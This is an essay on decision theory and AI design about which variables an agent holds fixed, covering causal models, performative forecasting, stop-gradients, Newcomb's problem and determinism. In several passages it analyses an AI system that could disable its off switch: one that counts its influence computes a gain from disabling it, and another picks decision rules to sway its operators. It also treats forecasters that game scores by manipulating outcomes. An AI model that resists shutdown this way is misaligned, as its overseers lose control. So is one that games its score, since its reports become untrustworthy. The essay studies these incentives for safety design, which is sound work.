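# Whether there is a principled way to choose which variables an agent holds fixed

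## What it means for an agent to hold a variable fixed

In decision theory and AI design, an agent is anything that compares options and picks one, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. To compare options, the agent needs some view of what would follow from each, and any such view treats some variables as responding to the agent's choice and others as given. This division is the agent's boundary. An agent holds a variable fixed when it compares its options without taking into account how that variable would respond to its choice. For example, a weather forecaster picks a number to match tomorrow's rain without considering how to change the rain. A proposed safe AI system might treat its off switch the same way, so that it never ranks its plans by their effects on the switch.

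The boundary is trivial for the rain, since no forecast changes the weather, but a capable system could affect the off switch. A variable is fixed by fact if the agent's available decisions do not change it. It is fixed by stipulation if the agent could change it but its designers built the agent to treat it as given. The philosophical problem is whether anything beyond a designer's preference can justify a stipulated boundary, and whether calling a variable "fixed by fact" also involves some stipulation.

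### Causal models, and the difference between observing and setting

Most work on the problem uses causal models. A causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a rule that gives its value or probability based on its direct causes. In a diagram of the model, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected and 0 if it is not. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter and 0 otherwise. Meat on the grill cooks to the level of the flame. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, someone presses the igniter and the meat is on the grill, the meat comes out well done.

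An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. For example, someone might pour kerosene into the grill and light a low flame with a match. We represent this by replacing the rule for the flame with "flame = 1". This removes the arrows into the flame but keeps the arrow from the flame to the meat, so the meat comes out rare while the gas level remains at 3. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) formally defines an intervention in the same way, as holding the chosen variables at chosen values and leaving the mechanism of every other variable unchanged.

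Setting a variable is different from observing it. A low flame that someone observes is evidence about the knob, but a low flame that someone makes with kerosene is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a numerical example, in which Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas do not cause migraines, but someone who sees her eat one should put the chance of a migraine at about 0.65, against 0.12 if she goes without. If a coin toss decides whether she eats a banana, the chance is 0.26 either way. The usual notation is Pr(migraine | banana) for observing and Pr(migraine | do(banana)) for setting.

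A causal cut removes one or more arrows from a causal model, so that influence along them does not count. An intervention on a variable cuts every arrow into it, but an agent that holds a variable fixed only has to cut the route from its own decision to that variable. The variable can still respond to everything else.

### A forecast that changes what it forecasts

The difference that a cut makes shows up in a small example. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied forecasters whose announcements affect the outcome, such as a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Take one member of the family of cases they simulated. A forecaster announces a probability p for some event, people react, and the event then has probability

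q = 0.1 + 0.6p.

An announcement of 0 leaves the event with a 10 per cent chance, and an announcement of 1 raises this to 70 per cent. Afterwards the forecaster pays (1−p)² if the event happened and p² if it did not, so the penalty it should expect is

q(1−p)² + (1−q)p².

This is the Brier score, a standard way to score forecasts. It is "strictly proper", which means that when the forecast has no effect on the event, only the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty.

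Suppose the forecaster holds q fixed. The slope of the penalty in p is then 2(p−q), which is zero only at p = q. Because the announcement actually affects q, with q = 0.1 + 0.6p, the two are equal only at p = 0.25. This forecast is accurate, and its expected penalty is 0.1875.

Suppose instead that the forecaster optimises through q, replacing it with 0.1 + 0.6p. The penalty becomes 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p², which rises from p = 0 to p = 1, so the best announcement is 0. The true probability is then 0.1 and the penalty is 0.10. The forecaster minimises its penalty by calling the event impossible, even though it knows the event will happen one time in ten.

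Rewriting the penalty as (p−q)² + q(1−q) shows where the gain comes from. The first term is the penalty for inaccuracy, and the second is the penalty for the event being hard to predict, which even a perfectly accurate forecaster incurs.

| Announced p | Resulting q | Inaccuracy (p−q)² | Unpredictability q(1−q) | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.0036 | 0.1344 | 0.1380 |
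| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.0036 | 0.2244 | 0.2280 |

The forecaster loses a hundredth of a point in accuracy by announcing 0, but gains almost ten times as much because the announcement makes the event rarer and therefore easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which exactly one accurate forecast exists and some inaccurate forecast scores better. For events with two outcomes, a designer can choose a rule that makes the error as small as desired, but only with stakes that differ enormously from one probability to another. No rule does this for three or more outcomes. In their simulations with five outcomes and randomly drawn influences, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probability distribution was 0.10.

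### The general form, and the stop-gradient

Let x be the agent's choice, y the other variables, and y(x) their response to x. The agent's objective is J(x, y(x)), so x affects it both directly and through y. An agent that optimises through y looks for the x that maximises J(x, y(x)). An agent that holds y fixed settles on an x* that maximises J(x, y(x*)) over x, keeping y at y(x*) while it considers alternatives. For the forecaster, x is p, y is q, and J is the negative of the penalty.

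In machine learning, a programmer can hold a variable fixed with a stop-gradient. To train a neural network, a program calculates the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. In JAX, a machine learning library, the stop-gradient function returns its input unchanged, but the gradient calculation treats the result as a constant. At x = 3, the function x² has the value 9 and the slope 6; with a stop-gradient around x, the value is still 9 but the slope is 0. The documentation for *tf.stop_gradient* in TensorFlow, another machine learning library, recommends the function when programmers "need to pretend that the value was a constant".

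In the forecaster's case, the full slope of the penalty is 2(p−q) + 0.6(1−2p), where the second term is the effect p has on the penalty by changing q. At the accurate forecast of 0.25, the first term is zero and the second is 0.3, so a learner that follows the full slope lowers its announcement until it reaches 0. A stop-gradient around q removes the second term, so the learner settles at 0.25.

Temporal-difference learning is a common method by which a program learns to estimate how much reward will follow from a given situation. The program corrects its estimate for one situation towards a target, which is the reward it has just received plus its own estimate for the next situation. The target depends on the same parameters that the program is adjusting, but the standard method holds the target fixed. In a worked example in *Higher-order derivatives*, a page of the documentation for the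 JAX library, the first parameter moves up by 1.2 if the program ignores this dependence and down by 1.2 if it accounts for it.

According to the same page, the standard update "is not the gradient of any loss function". An agent with a boundary is therefore not, in general, an ordinary maximiser with a narrower goal. When there is a single number to choose, as in the forecaster's case, some function always has the required slope (here 0.4p² − 0.2p, which is not the penalty), but with many parameters there may be no such function. The stop-gradient specifies a search procedure, and the agent's behaviour is determined by where that search settles.

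### Variables, arrows and values

The phrase "what the agent holds fixed" conflates three choices that a designer can make separately: which variables to include in the model, which arrows to cut, and at what value to hold the variable.

Anyone who uses a model holds fixed whatever it omits. A grill needs oxygen, so someone who uses a model of the grill that leaves oxygen out assumes there is enough of it. Similarly, a forecaster whose model leaves out readers holds their reaction fixed, even if nobody decided that it should be. Adding an omitted variable can remove the need for such an assumption. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) imagine a forecaster of Covid-19 cases. If the announced probability of many cases is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and cases stay few.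 Otherwise it does nothing and cases are many, so no announcement can be correct. But the forecaster can add the policy to the model and give one forecast for each policy, predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. These forecasts are correct however people react to them, because the forecast affects cases only through the policy. Once the policy is given, the facts determine the probability of many cases, and nobody has to stipulate anything.

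Even with the new variable, the forecast still affects which policy the government adopts, and a forecaster may score better under one policy than under the other. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail to elicit correct forecasts even in this improved setting. Someone still has to decide whether the forecaster should count its influence on the policy, which means deciding whether to keep the arrow from the forecast to the policy.

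A more detailed model gives the designer more arrows to cut. Suppose one arrow runs from the announcement to the readers' reaction and another from the reaction to the event. Cutting either arrow keeps the announcement from influencing q. But suppose the forecaster also earns a fee for every reader who acts on its forecast. If the designer cuts the first arrow, the forecaster holds both q and the fee fixed when it compares announcements. If the designer cuts the second, the forecaster holds q fixed but still tries to get readers to act on its forecast. A model without readers has only one arrow, from the announcement to the event, so it can't represent this difference.

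An agent that holds a variable fixed must also choose a value for it. If a forecaster holds q at 0.4 and announces 0.4, the true probability turns out to be 0.34. If it then holds q at 0.34 and announces that, the probability is 0.304. Each round removes two fifths of the remaining distance to 0.25, where the value held equals the probability it produces. This example has exactly one such point, but Oesterheld and colleagues give a formula for the bank run under which three announcements are accurate: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A forecaster that starts below 0.6 and corrects itself each round ends at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9. Both forecasts are accurate and carry an expected penalty of 0.09, but in one case the bank will probably survive and in the other it probably will not. Telling the forecaster to hold q fixed does not determine which of these forecasts it should make. In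 the simple Covid-19 case, before the policy enters the model, no value held equals the probability it produces.

### False belief and uncounted influence

An agent that leaves a response out of its comparison may believe that there is no response, or it may know that there is one and not count it.

Two forecasters might both announce 0.25, and receive the same penalty, while holding different beliefs. One believes that q is 0.25 whatever it announces, and the other knows that q = 0.1 + 0.6p. If asked what the chance would be after an announcement of 0, the first would answer 0.25 and the second would correctly answer 0.1. The first forecaster holds q fixed only because its model is false. If it ever varies its announcements, it will find that the event's frequency moves with them, and nothing in its objective will then keep it from announcing 0. The second forecaster already knows this and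 still announces 0.25, so learning about its influence would not remove its boundary. Treutlein and Hudson describe a forecaster of this second sort in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), with the stop-gradient placed in front of its model of the world. The model may represent the forecast's influence correctly, but the forecaster does not optimise through it. They suggest that training on historical data, which the system cannot influence, might produce such a forecaster, though whether training really enforces a boundary is a separate question.

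The difference matters considerably for an off switch. An AI system that wrongly believes nobody can disable its switch is safe only until it learns otherwise, and even before then it may disable the switch by accident because it sees no need for care. A system that doesn't count its influence on the switch when choosing actions needs no such false belief and can know everything about the switch.

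However, a forecaster still influences an event when it doesn't count that influence in choosing what to announce. The accurate forecaster's announcement of 0.25 gives the event a probability of 0.25, whereas an announcement of 0 would have given it a probability of 0.10. If the event is a bank run, the accurate forecaster, which respects the boundary, causes two and a half times as many runs as one that games its score by announcing 0. Treutlein and Hudson therefore hold that the safest forecasters would predict only what they cannot influence, and they prefer the stop-gradient where influence is unavoidable.

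### "Partial Agency"

*Partial Agency* (2019), an essay by Abram Demski, collects cases of this kind. Demski calls an agent full if it uses every channel of influence it has to get what it wants, and partial if it optimises through some channels and ignores others. His leading example is belief. When its beliefs and the world disagree, a sensible agent changes its beliefs, even though changing the world would also close the gap. When the world falls short of its preferences, the agent is supposed to change the world and leave the preferences alone. Demski's other examples include an AI system that respects its off button, and causal decision theory, which counts fewer channels of influence as legitimate than its main rival does. They also include the Nash equilibrium, in which each player picks the best reply to the others' strategies and ignores the possibility that the others know its strategy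 and have adapted to it. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses, a player who took that possibility into account would drive straight on more often.

Demski observes that researchers tend to take sides. Those who want agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma are trying to remove barriers to full agency, and those who work on off switches are trying to add them. He had sympathised with the first group because he expected agents to become full agents in the long run. But he was puzzled that partial agency is everywhere. Evolution, markets and machine learning all push towards the maximum of something, so one would expect them to find and exploit any channel that improves the result. He wanted to know why optimisation through only some channels arises, and why it lasts if an agent that used the remaining channels would do better.

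Demski's tentative answer is that learning proceeds by repeated trials with feedback on each, so it rewards what helps within a trial and tends to miss influence from one trial to another. On this view partial agency is the default, and full agency would take special effort to produce. Rohin Shah, replying to *Partial Agency*, agreed that real learning processes leave things out but doubted that belief is an example of partial agency. He argued that nobody wants to minimise the gap between belief and world as an end in itself; agents want accurate beliefs for the sake of other goals, which already explains why they do not change the world to match their beliefs. Demski agreed that accuracy is a means, but replied that the one-way fit of belief to world still needs describing because designers of learning systems build it in as the target.

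Shah's point seems right as far as it goes, and it applies to more than belief. On this view, the reason for the boundary comes from the forecast's purpose. A newspaper that wants to inform its readers has a reason to make its forecaster hold q fixed, and a regulator that wants fewer bank runs may have a reason to do the opposite, although the announcement has the same effects in both cases. Holding the off switch fixed also serves a purpose, which is to keep people in control, but there the system could change the variable and its designers would rather it did not try. Defenders of causal decision theory would say that their boundary follows from what a decision can and cannot influence, not from anyone's purposes. If they are right, at least one boundary can be discovered rather than chosen. If they are wrong, it is unclear what could make one boundary right and another merely convenient.

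## The rule of holding fixed whatever one's decision cannot influence

Defenders of causal decision theory say an agent should hold fixed whatever its decision cannot influence, and optimise over the decision's effects on everything else.

### Fixed sets

The rule needs an account of influence. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, Heckerman and Shachter (1994) define influence in terms of decisions. They divide the variables in a problem into decision variables D, whose values a person chooses, and chance variables U, which the person affects at most indirectly. The fixed set F(D) contains every variable in U that takes the same value whatever the person chooses for D. In their example, someone decides whether to smoke and whether to change diet. Genotype is in the fixed set because neither decision alters the person's genes, but lung cancer is not in the set.

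The rule holds fixed the variables whose values the decision cannot influence, so an agent that looks only at probabilities can misapply it. Suppose someone bets on a fair coin. The probability of winning is one half whether they bet on heads or tails. But if the coin is going to land heads, a bet on heads wins and a bet on tails loses. The bet therefore influences whether they win, so winning is not in the fixed set.

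Heckerman and Shachter also define a conditional fixed set, F(D|C), which contains the variables that take the same value under any two choices that leave the variables in C the same. For example, if smoking and diet affect length of life only through lung cancer and cardiovascular status, then length of life is in F(D|C) when C consists of those two variables. In ordinary conditioning, someone has already observed C, but here C may depend on the decision, so nobody can observe it before choosing.

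They then define a set of variables C as a cause of x with respect to D if x is outside F(D) but inside F(D|C), and no smaller subset of C meets these conditions. By this definition, smoking causes lung cancer with respect to the decision to smoke, but genotype causes nothing with respect to smoking and diet. In a later paper, *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), Heckerman and Shachter prove that a chance variable can be among the causes of something only if the decisions can change that variable.

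Now suppose that gene therapy becomes available. Genotype leaves the fixed set, and smoking and genotype together become the causes of lung cancer. The person has gained an option, but nothing about lungs, tobacco or genes has changed. More generally, if an agent can decline a new option, every choice that could already change a variable is still available. A new option can therefore remove variables from the fixed set but never add any.

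Each variable must also refer to a specific time. A cook deciding whether to add a sixth egg to an omelette cannot affect how many eggs are already in the bowl, but does affect how many will be there afterwards. As Heckerman and Shachter point out, these are different variables, and only the earlier one is in the fixed set. It is also the only one the cook can observe before deciding.

### Whose fixed set?

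Heckerman and Shachter call membership in the fixed set "subjective". One person may believe that smoking causes lung cancer. Another may believe that a gene causes the cancer and that smoking has no effect on it, so this person holds lung cancer fixed when deciding whether to smoke. Heckerman and Shachter regard both people as correct, as long as each acts consistently with their beliefs.

If the rule is supposed to find a boundary that nobody chose, letting the fixed set vary with the agent's beliefs seems too permissive, because an agent could then move its boundary by changing its mind. Letting the set vary with the available options is harmless, since which options an agent has is a fact about the agent. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) offers a way to separate what a decision influences from what the agent believes it influences. It represents the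 world by a set of equations and adds a variable for the agent's own model of those equations, which may be wrong. In the world's equations, an intervention on smoking leaves a person's genes unchanged because genes are not downstream of smoking, whether or not the agent's model represents this correctly.

This separation lets us say that the second smoker made a mistake. The smoker's model treated lung cancer as fixed, but it was not fixed under the equations that produced it. "Fixed by fact" refers to those equations, and an agent that follows the rule works from its best estimate of them. This assumes that a correct causal model exists for the agent's model to match, which causal realists accept and their opponents dispute.

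### Causal decision theory

Causal decision theory turns the rule into a formula. Around 1980 the philosophers Brian Skyrms and David Lewis developed versions in which the value of an act A is

U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K).

Here K ranges over hypotheses about what the agent cannot influence, P(K) is the agent's probability for each, and u(A, K) is how good the outcome would be if the agent did A and K were true. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson, 2020) sets out Lewis's version, in which each K specifies the outcome that each available act would bring about. The agent influences the outcome but not which K is true.

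The rule holds K fixed by using P(K), which is the same for every act. Evidential decision theory, the main rival, instead uses P(K|A), the probability of K given that the agent does A. This probability can differ between acts even when they have no influence on K, because an act can be evidence about K.

The two theories give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Kment (2023) calculates the value of each option in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. By evidential reasoning, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000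 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. By causal reasoning, the agent assigns some probability m to the million being there, and m is the same for both options.

| | Million in the box | Box empty | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 | $1,000,000 × m |
| Two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 × m + $1,000 |

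Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more for every value of m, so the predictor's accuracy makes no difference to the causal comparison. In support of taking both, Nozick argued that an agent who could see into the opaque box would take both boxes whatever it saw. The agent already knows this, so it should take both without looking.

Evidential decision theorists reply that people who take one box nearly always leave as millionaires and people who take two hardly ever do. Sandgren and Williamson call this a red herring, because the two-boxers were poor as a result of what the predictor did yesterday, and each of them left with $1,000 more than the opaque box held. Both sides agree about what the agent can influence but disagree about whether a lack of influence is a reason to hold something fixed. Newcomb's problem therefore tests the rule itself, and philosophers have not agreed on the result.

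Causal decision theorists often state their view as advice to choose the act with the best effects. An example from Kment favours the "holding fixed" version instead. You and Mary each have a button, and the world will improve tomorrow if either of you presses. Mary is certain to press hers shortly after 8 p.m., and yours works only before then. If you press, you will cause the improvement, and if you don't, Mary will. An agent that wants its act to cause good outcomes has a reason to press. But if you care only that the world improves, pressing gains you nothing. An agent that holds Mary's action fixed and asks what would happen under each option gets this right.

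### The act and the rule behind it

So far the agent's decision has been an act, such as picking up a box, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem never sees the act. She works out beforehand how the agent decides by studying it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents this by giving each variable in a causal model a second variable, called its mechanism, which sets how the first responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule influences the act directly and influences the prediction through the predictor's own mechanism.

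If the agent compares interventions on its act, each intervention cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the act and leaves the prediction unchanged, so the agent takes two boxes. If it compares interventions on its decision rule, both the act and the prediction respond. A rule of taking one box is then worth $990,000, so the agent takes one box. Both calculations use the same causal model and hold fixed whatever the decision cannot influence, but the contents of the box are held fixed only when the interventions are on the act.

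This can lead an agent to treat as variable something it can see. Suppose that both boxes are transparent and that the predictor fills the second one if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that compares acts would take both boxes on seeing the million and get $1,001,000, but the predictor usually foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so the agent wins only $11,000 on average. An agent with the rule of taking only the full box wins $990,010 on average. But it must leave behind $1,000 that it can see, and MacDermott and colleagues show that to do this it has to ignore what it observes when it evaluates its rule. This fits Heckerman and Shachter's proof that nobody can observe a variable outside the fixed set before making the decision. An agent that sees a full box and then "chooses its rule" is therefore choosing as if it had not looked.

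The idea of changing a decision rule is also ambiguous. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against a copy that runs the same source code. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Changing the agent's rule could mean changing the program on this one machine, which leaves the twin unchanged, or changing what the code does wherever it runs, which changes the twin too. Functional decision theory, a newer rival to the causal and evidential theories, uses the wider meaning.

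| What the agent treats as its decision | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its act | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Its rule, on this machine | one box | one box | defect |
| Its rule, wherever the code runs | one box | one box | cooperate |

On the widest reading, an agent needs to know what follows from a change in what its code does everywhere, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say how it would find out. An agent can in principle learn what follows from an act through randomised trials, and what follows from a decision rule on one machine through trials that assign such rules. Levinstein and Soares (2020), who defend functional decision theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, likewise admit that the theory needs an account of what would be true if something logically impossible were true.

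The rule of holding fixed what one's decision cannot influence gives no answer until someone identifies the decision. For a person already standing in front of the boxes, the natural candidate seems to be the act, because the person's decision rule already influenced the predictor yesterday. For someone programming an agent that will face the predictor next week, the prediction is an effect of the decision, so a designer who accepts causal decision theory would build an agent that takes one box. The designer and the agent can agree on the rule and on every fact but still hold different variables fixed, because they make different decisions.

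### When the past and the laws determine the act

Determinism poses a problem for the rule even when the decision is plainly an act. Under determinism, the state of the world at any one time and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens at every other time. No decision influences the distant past or the laws, so the rule holds both fixed. But together they entail the act, so an agent that holds both fixed has only one option to consider. To compare several options, it has to let the past or the laws vary.

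In most decisions this would go unnoticed, but it matters in one that the philosopher Arif Ahmed constructed in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Suzie, who is certain of determinism, must choose between Bet 1 and Bet 2, both of which are on a proposition P. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now takes Bet 2.

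| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

P concerns the distant past, so Suzie cannot influence it. If p is her probability for P, Bet 1 has a causal value of 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and Bet 2 has a causal value of p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is therefore worth $9 more whatever p is, by the same reasoning that favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yet Suzie knows that if she takes Bet 1, then P is false and she loses $1, and that if she takes Bet 2, then P is true and she wins $1. Bet 1 looks attractive because of the $10 win it offers and the $10 loss it avoids, but she is certain that neither outcome will occur.

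Ahmed reports that everyone he tried the case on preferred Bet 2, including causal decision theorists, who denied that their theory favours Bet 1. The case is therefore more awkward for them than Newcomb's problem, where many people are happy to take two boxes. It also needs no fantastic predictor, just an agent who believes in determinism, and a variant works even without strict determinism. Suppose that the laws make some past condition Q 20 per cent likely if Suzie takes Bet 1 and 80 per cent likely if she takes Bet 2. Bet 1 pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Causal reasoning favours Bet 1 by $2 whatever the probability of Q, but Suzie should expect to lose 20 cents on Bet 1 and to win 20 cents on Bet 2.

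Elga (2021), who is sympathetic to causal decision theorists, proves in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that a large family of formulas cannot avoid the problem. Let T be a deterministic theory that the agent believes with probability t. Let H be the proposition that the world at the start of 1900 was in a state that, if T is true, leads the agent to raise its hand now. The agent wants to hold the probabilities of both T and H fixed while it compares raising its hand with not raising it.

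If the agent raises its hand, H is true wherever T is true, so the probability of H is at least t, the probability of T. If it does not, H is false wherever T is true, so the probability of H is at most 1 − t. Holding H fixed means giving it the same probability in both cases, which is possible only if t is no more than one half. An agent that is 90 per cent confident of T, for example, would need a probability for H that is at least 0.9 and at most 0.1. So an agent that thinks a deterministic theory more likely than not cannot hold both the theory and the past fixed, even though it is certain that it influences neither.

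### What gives way

Lewis held the past fixed and let the laws vary. On his account, if Suzie had acted differently, history would have been the same until just before her choice, when a small violation of the actual laws would have occurred. Most causal decision theorists use this account, and it leads to Bet 1. It also goes wrong when the bet is about the laws. Suppose an agent wins a dollar for correctly answering whether T is a law, and is nearly certain that it is. If "yes" would win, then "no" would have won too, because T would have been false if the agent had acted differently after the same past. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* shows that "no" then scores at least as high as "yes", however confident the agent is in T.

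Cian Dorr instead holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ, perhaps only in microscopic detail. Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing Ahmed's argument in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, thinks that Dorr makes a strong case and notes that Dorr's view leads to the bets Ahmed prefers. But Kment shows that the bet can be rewritten to exploit an agent that holds the laws fixed, just as the original exploits one that holds the past fixed. The new proposition states that the laws, whatever they are, combine with yesterday's actual state to determine that Suzie takes Bet 2, and the payoffs stay the same. An agent that holds the laws fixed treats this proposition as given, so Bet 1 is again ahead by $9.

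Sandgren and Williamson keep Lewis's formula, but the agent first excludes any outcome that it is certain would require a violation of the laws, and rescales its probabilities for the rest. In Suzie's case this removes the $10 win and the $10 loss, leaving −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2. Newcomb's problem is unaffected, since a mistaken prediction breaks no law, so the agent still takes two boxes. Sandgren and Williamson don't settle how certain the agent has to be. If it must be completely certain, then an agent that is 99 per cent sure of what the past determines goes back to Bet 1. If high confidence is enough, someone has to pick a threshold. Since hardly anybody is completely certain of determinism, this leaves open most of the cases that people could face.

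James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, denies that Suzie has a decision to make. He argues that when the states in a decision table already settle the act, the agent is only finding out what it will do. Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case in which advice still seems possible, involving three possible pasts. The first determines that the agent takes option 2, and the other two determine that it takes option 1. Option 1 pays 0 under the first past, −100 under the second and 200 under the third. Option 2 pays 100 under the first past and 0 under the others. Barbara is nearly certain of the second past, and Ian is nearly certain of the third. It would be odd to have no advice for them. By Sandgren and Williamson's method, Barbara should take option 2 and Ian should take option 1.

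Kment's solution stays closest to the rule. He holds fixed every fact that the decision does not causally affect, including the laws of nature, and evaluates each option assuming it is compatible with all of them. This amounts to evidential reasoning if the agent thinks those facts determine its act, and to causal reasoning if it thinks they do not. An agent that is unsure takes an average weighted by its confidence in each. Suzie therefore takes Bet 2. But an agent that is certain of determinism also reasons evidentially in Newcomb's problem and takes one box, which counts heavily against the solution for anyone who adopted the rule because it favours taking both boxes. McNamara counts Kment and Brian Hedden among those who would replace causal decision theory, while Dmitri Gallow keeps it and changes the account of counterfactuals, the statements of what would happen if something were different.

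McNamara thinks that what an agent should hold fixed depends on the question at issue. If the question is whether T is a law, the agent holds the answer fixed when it considers acting differently. In another context, it might hold something else fixed. Elga had mentioned this approach and worried about decisions that combine a bet on the laws with a bet on the past, because it is not obvious which question should determine what the agent holds fixed.

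In ordinary decisions these theories rarely disagree. If the past has to differ for someone to leave their umbrella at home, it can differ in the positions of a few particles that don't affect anyone's payoffs. Determinism therefore gives that person no reason to stop holding the rain fixed. But it does show that the rule is incomplete, because the agent influences neither the past nor the laws, and so the rule cannot determine which of them to hold fixed.

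Appealing to what is already settled can support the rule only if the past is settled in a way that the future is not, as it seems to be. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, assumes that facts about the future are just as settled as facts about the past. If so, being settled can't distinguish what an agent can influence from what it can't either, because tomorrow's state of the off switch is as settled as yesterday's, and an agent may still influence it.

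### Fixed by fact and fixed by stipulation

The off switch raises a more practical difficulty. Suppose an AI system values finishing a task at 10 and being stopped at 0. It expects people to press the switch with probability 0.3, and it could disable the switch but would lose 1 unit of value by doing so. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it disables the switch, it gets 10 − 1 = 9. The rule does not hold the switch fixed, because the system's decision can influence it, so a system that follows the rule takes the gain from disabling the switch into account and disables it.

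The system's designers want it to hold the switch fixed. It would then use the probability 0.3 for both options, so disabling the switch would be worth 7 − 1 = 6 and leaving it alone would be worth 7. This gives the behaviour the designers want, but they have only stipulated that the switch is fixed, and the rule doesn't support holding it fixed. If the system disables the switch, it should not expect a value of 6.

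Designers could instead try to make the switch fixed in fact by removing every option that affects it, for instance by keeping the hardware out of the system's reach. The switch would then be in the fixed set, and an ordinary causal decision theorist would leave it alone without any special design. But this works only while the system lacks those options. The switch would leave the fixed set once the system learned to persuade the person who presses it, just as genotype did when gene therapy arrived, and the rule would then count in favour of persuading them.

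A system's decision rule may influence a shutdown switch that its acts cannot. Suppose that operators read the system's code tonight and decide tomorrow morning whether to shut it down. By the time the system acts, the operators have already decided, so a system that compares acts holds their decision fixed. A system that compares decision rules, like the agent that takes one box, treats the operators' decision as depending on its rule, so it may prefer whatever rule they would approve of. A designer who relies on the system being unable to influence the switch must therefore also settle whether the system compares acts or rules.

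The main attraction of a stipulated boundary is that it need not move when the system gains options. But evidence bears on it differently than on a boundary based on influence. If an agent deciding whether to smoke wrongly holds lung cancer fixed, facts about smoking can show the mistake. A designer who has the system hold the switch fixed already knows that the system can influence it, so no discovery about the switch could show that the designer was wrong.

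## The view that what to hold fixed is a modelling choice

A smoker who holds lung cancer fixed makes a mistake only if there is a fact about what smoking influences. One argument, which goes back to Bertrand Russell, casts doubt on facts of this kind:

1. The laws of physics are equations, and they do not mark any quantity as a cause or an effect.
2. A single equation fits several causal models, which place the arrows, and therefore the cuts, differently.
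3. Nothing else makes one of these models the right one.
4. So whoever builds the model is free to choose among them, and what an agent holds fixed is part of that choice.

The conclusion would suit anyone who wants to make an AI system safe by stipulating what it holds fixed. If no boundary is correct, a system that holds its off switch fixed is not making a mistake. The first two premises are fairly secure, but the third is much harder to defend.

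### Equations without causes

In 1913 Russell wrote that when bodies move under each other's gravity, nothing in their motion is a cause or an effect, and "there is merely a formula". Eagle (2023), in *Causal Fictionalism*, quotes this passage and finds the same in later physics. The laws link the state of the world at one time to its state at nearby times, both earlier and later.

The laws also do not pick out anything local as a cause. Under relativity, predicting what will happen at some spot one second from now requires the present state of everything within a light-second, a ball about 300,000 kilometres in radius, because something could arrive from any part of it. The laws settle the outcome only if we include the whole ball, and they then give us no reason to single out one object in it. Eagle's example is a mosquito net, which prevents malaria only if nothing tears it. We cannot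 work out how likely a tear is from the laws alone, so to know whether nets work, we have to add a probability or a counterfactual from elsewhere.

Norton (2024), in *The Metaphysics of Causation*, supports the first premise with a dilemma: describing a science in terms of cause and effect either restricts what the science can contain or does not. Proposed restrictions have tended to fail. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, but his theory of gravity became the standard example of such action. Nineteenth-century writers identified causation with determinism, which quantum mechanics then contradicted. Later writers said that causes change the probabilities of their effects, but Norton describes indeterministic systems for which the physics supplies no probabilities. He concludes that causal description adds no facts to a science, and compares it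 to the way florists divide plants into flowers and weeds.

Norton gives Ohm's law, V = IR, as an example of an equation that people describe in causal terms. Here V is the voltage across a conductor, I the current through it and R its resistance. People find the law easier to use if they think of the voltage as pushing the current along. But the equation fits the opposite description equally well, with the current coming first and the voltage following, as the second premise claims.

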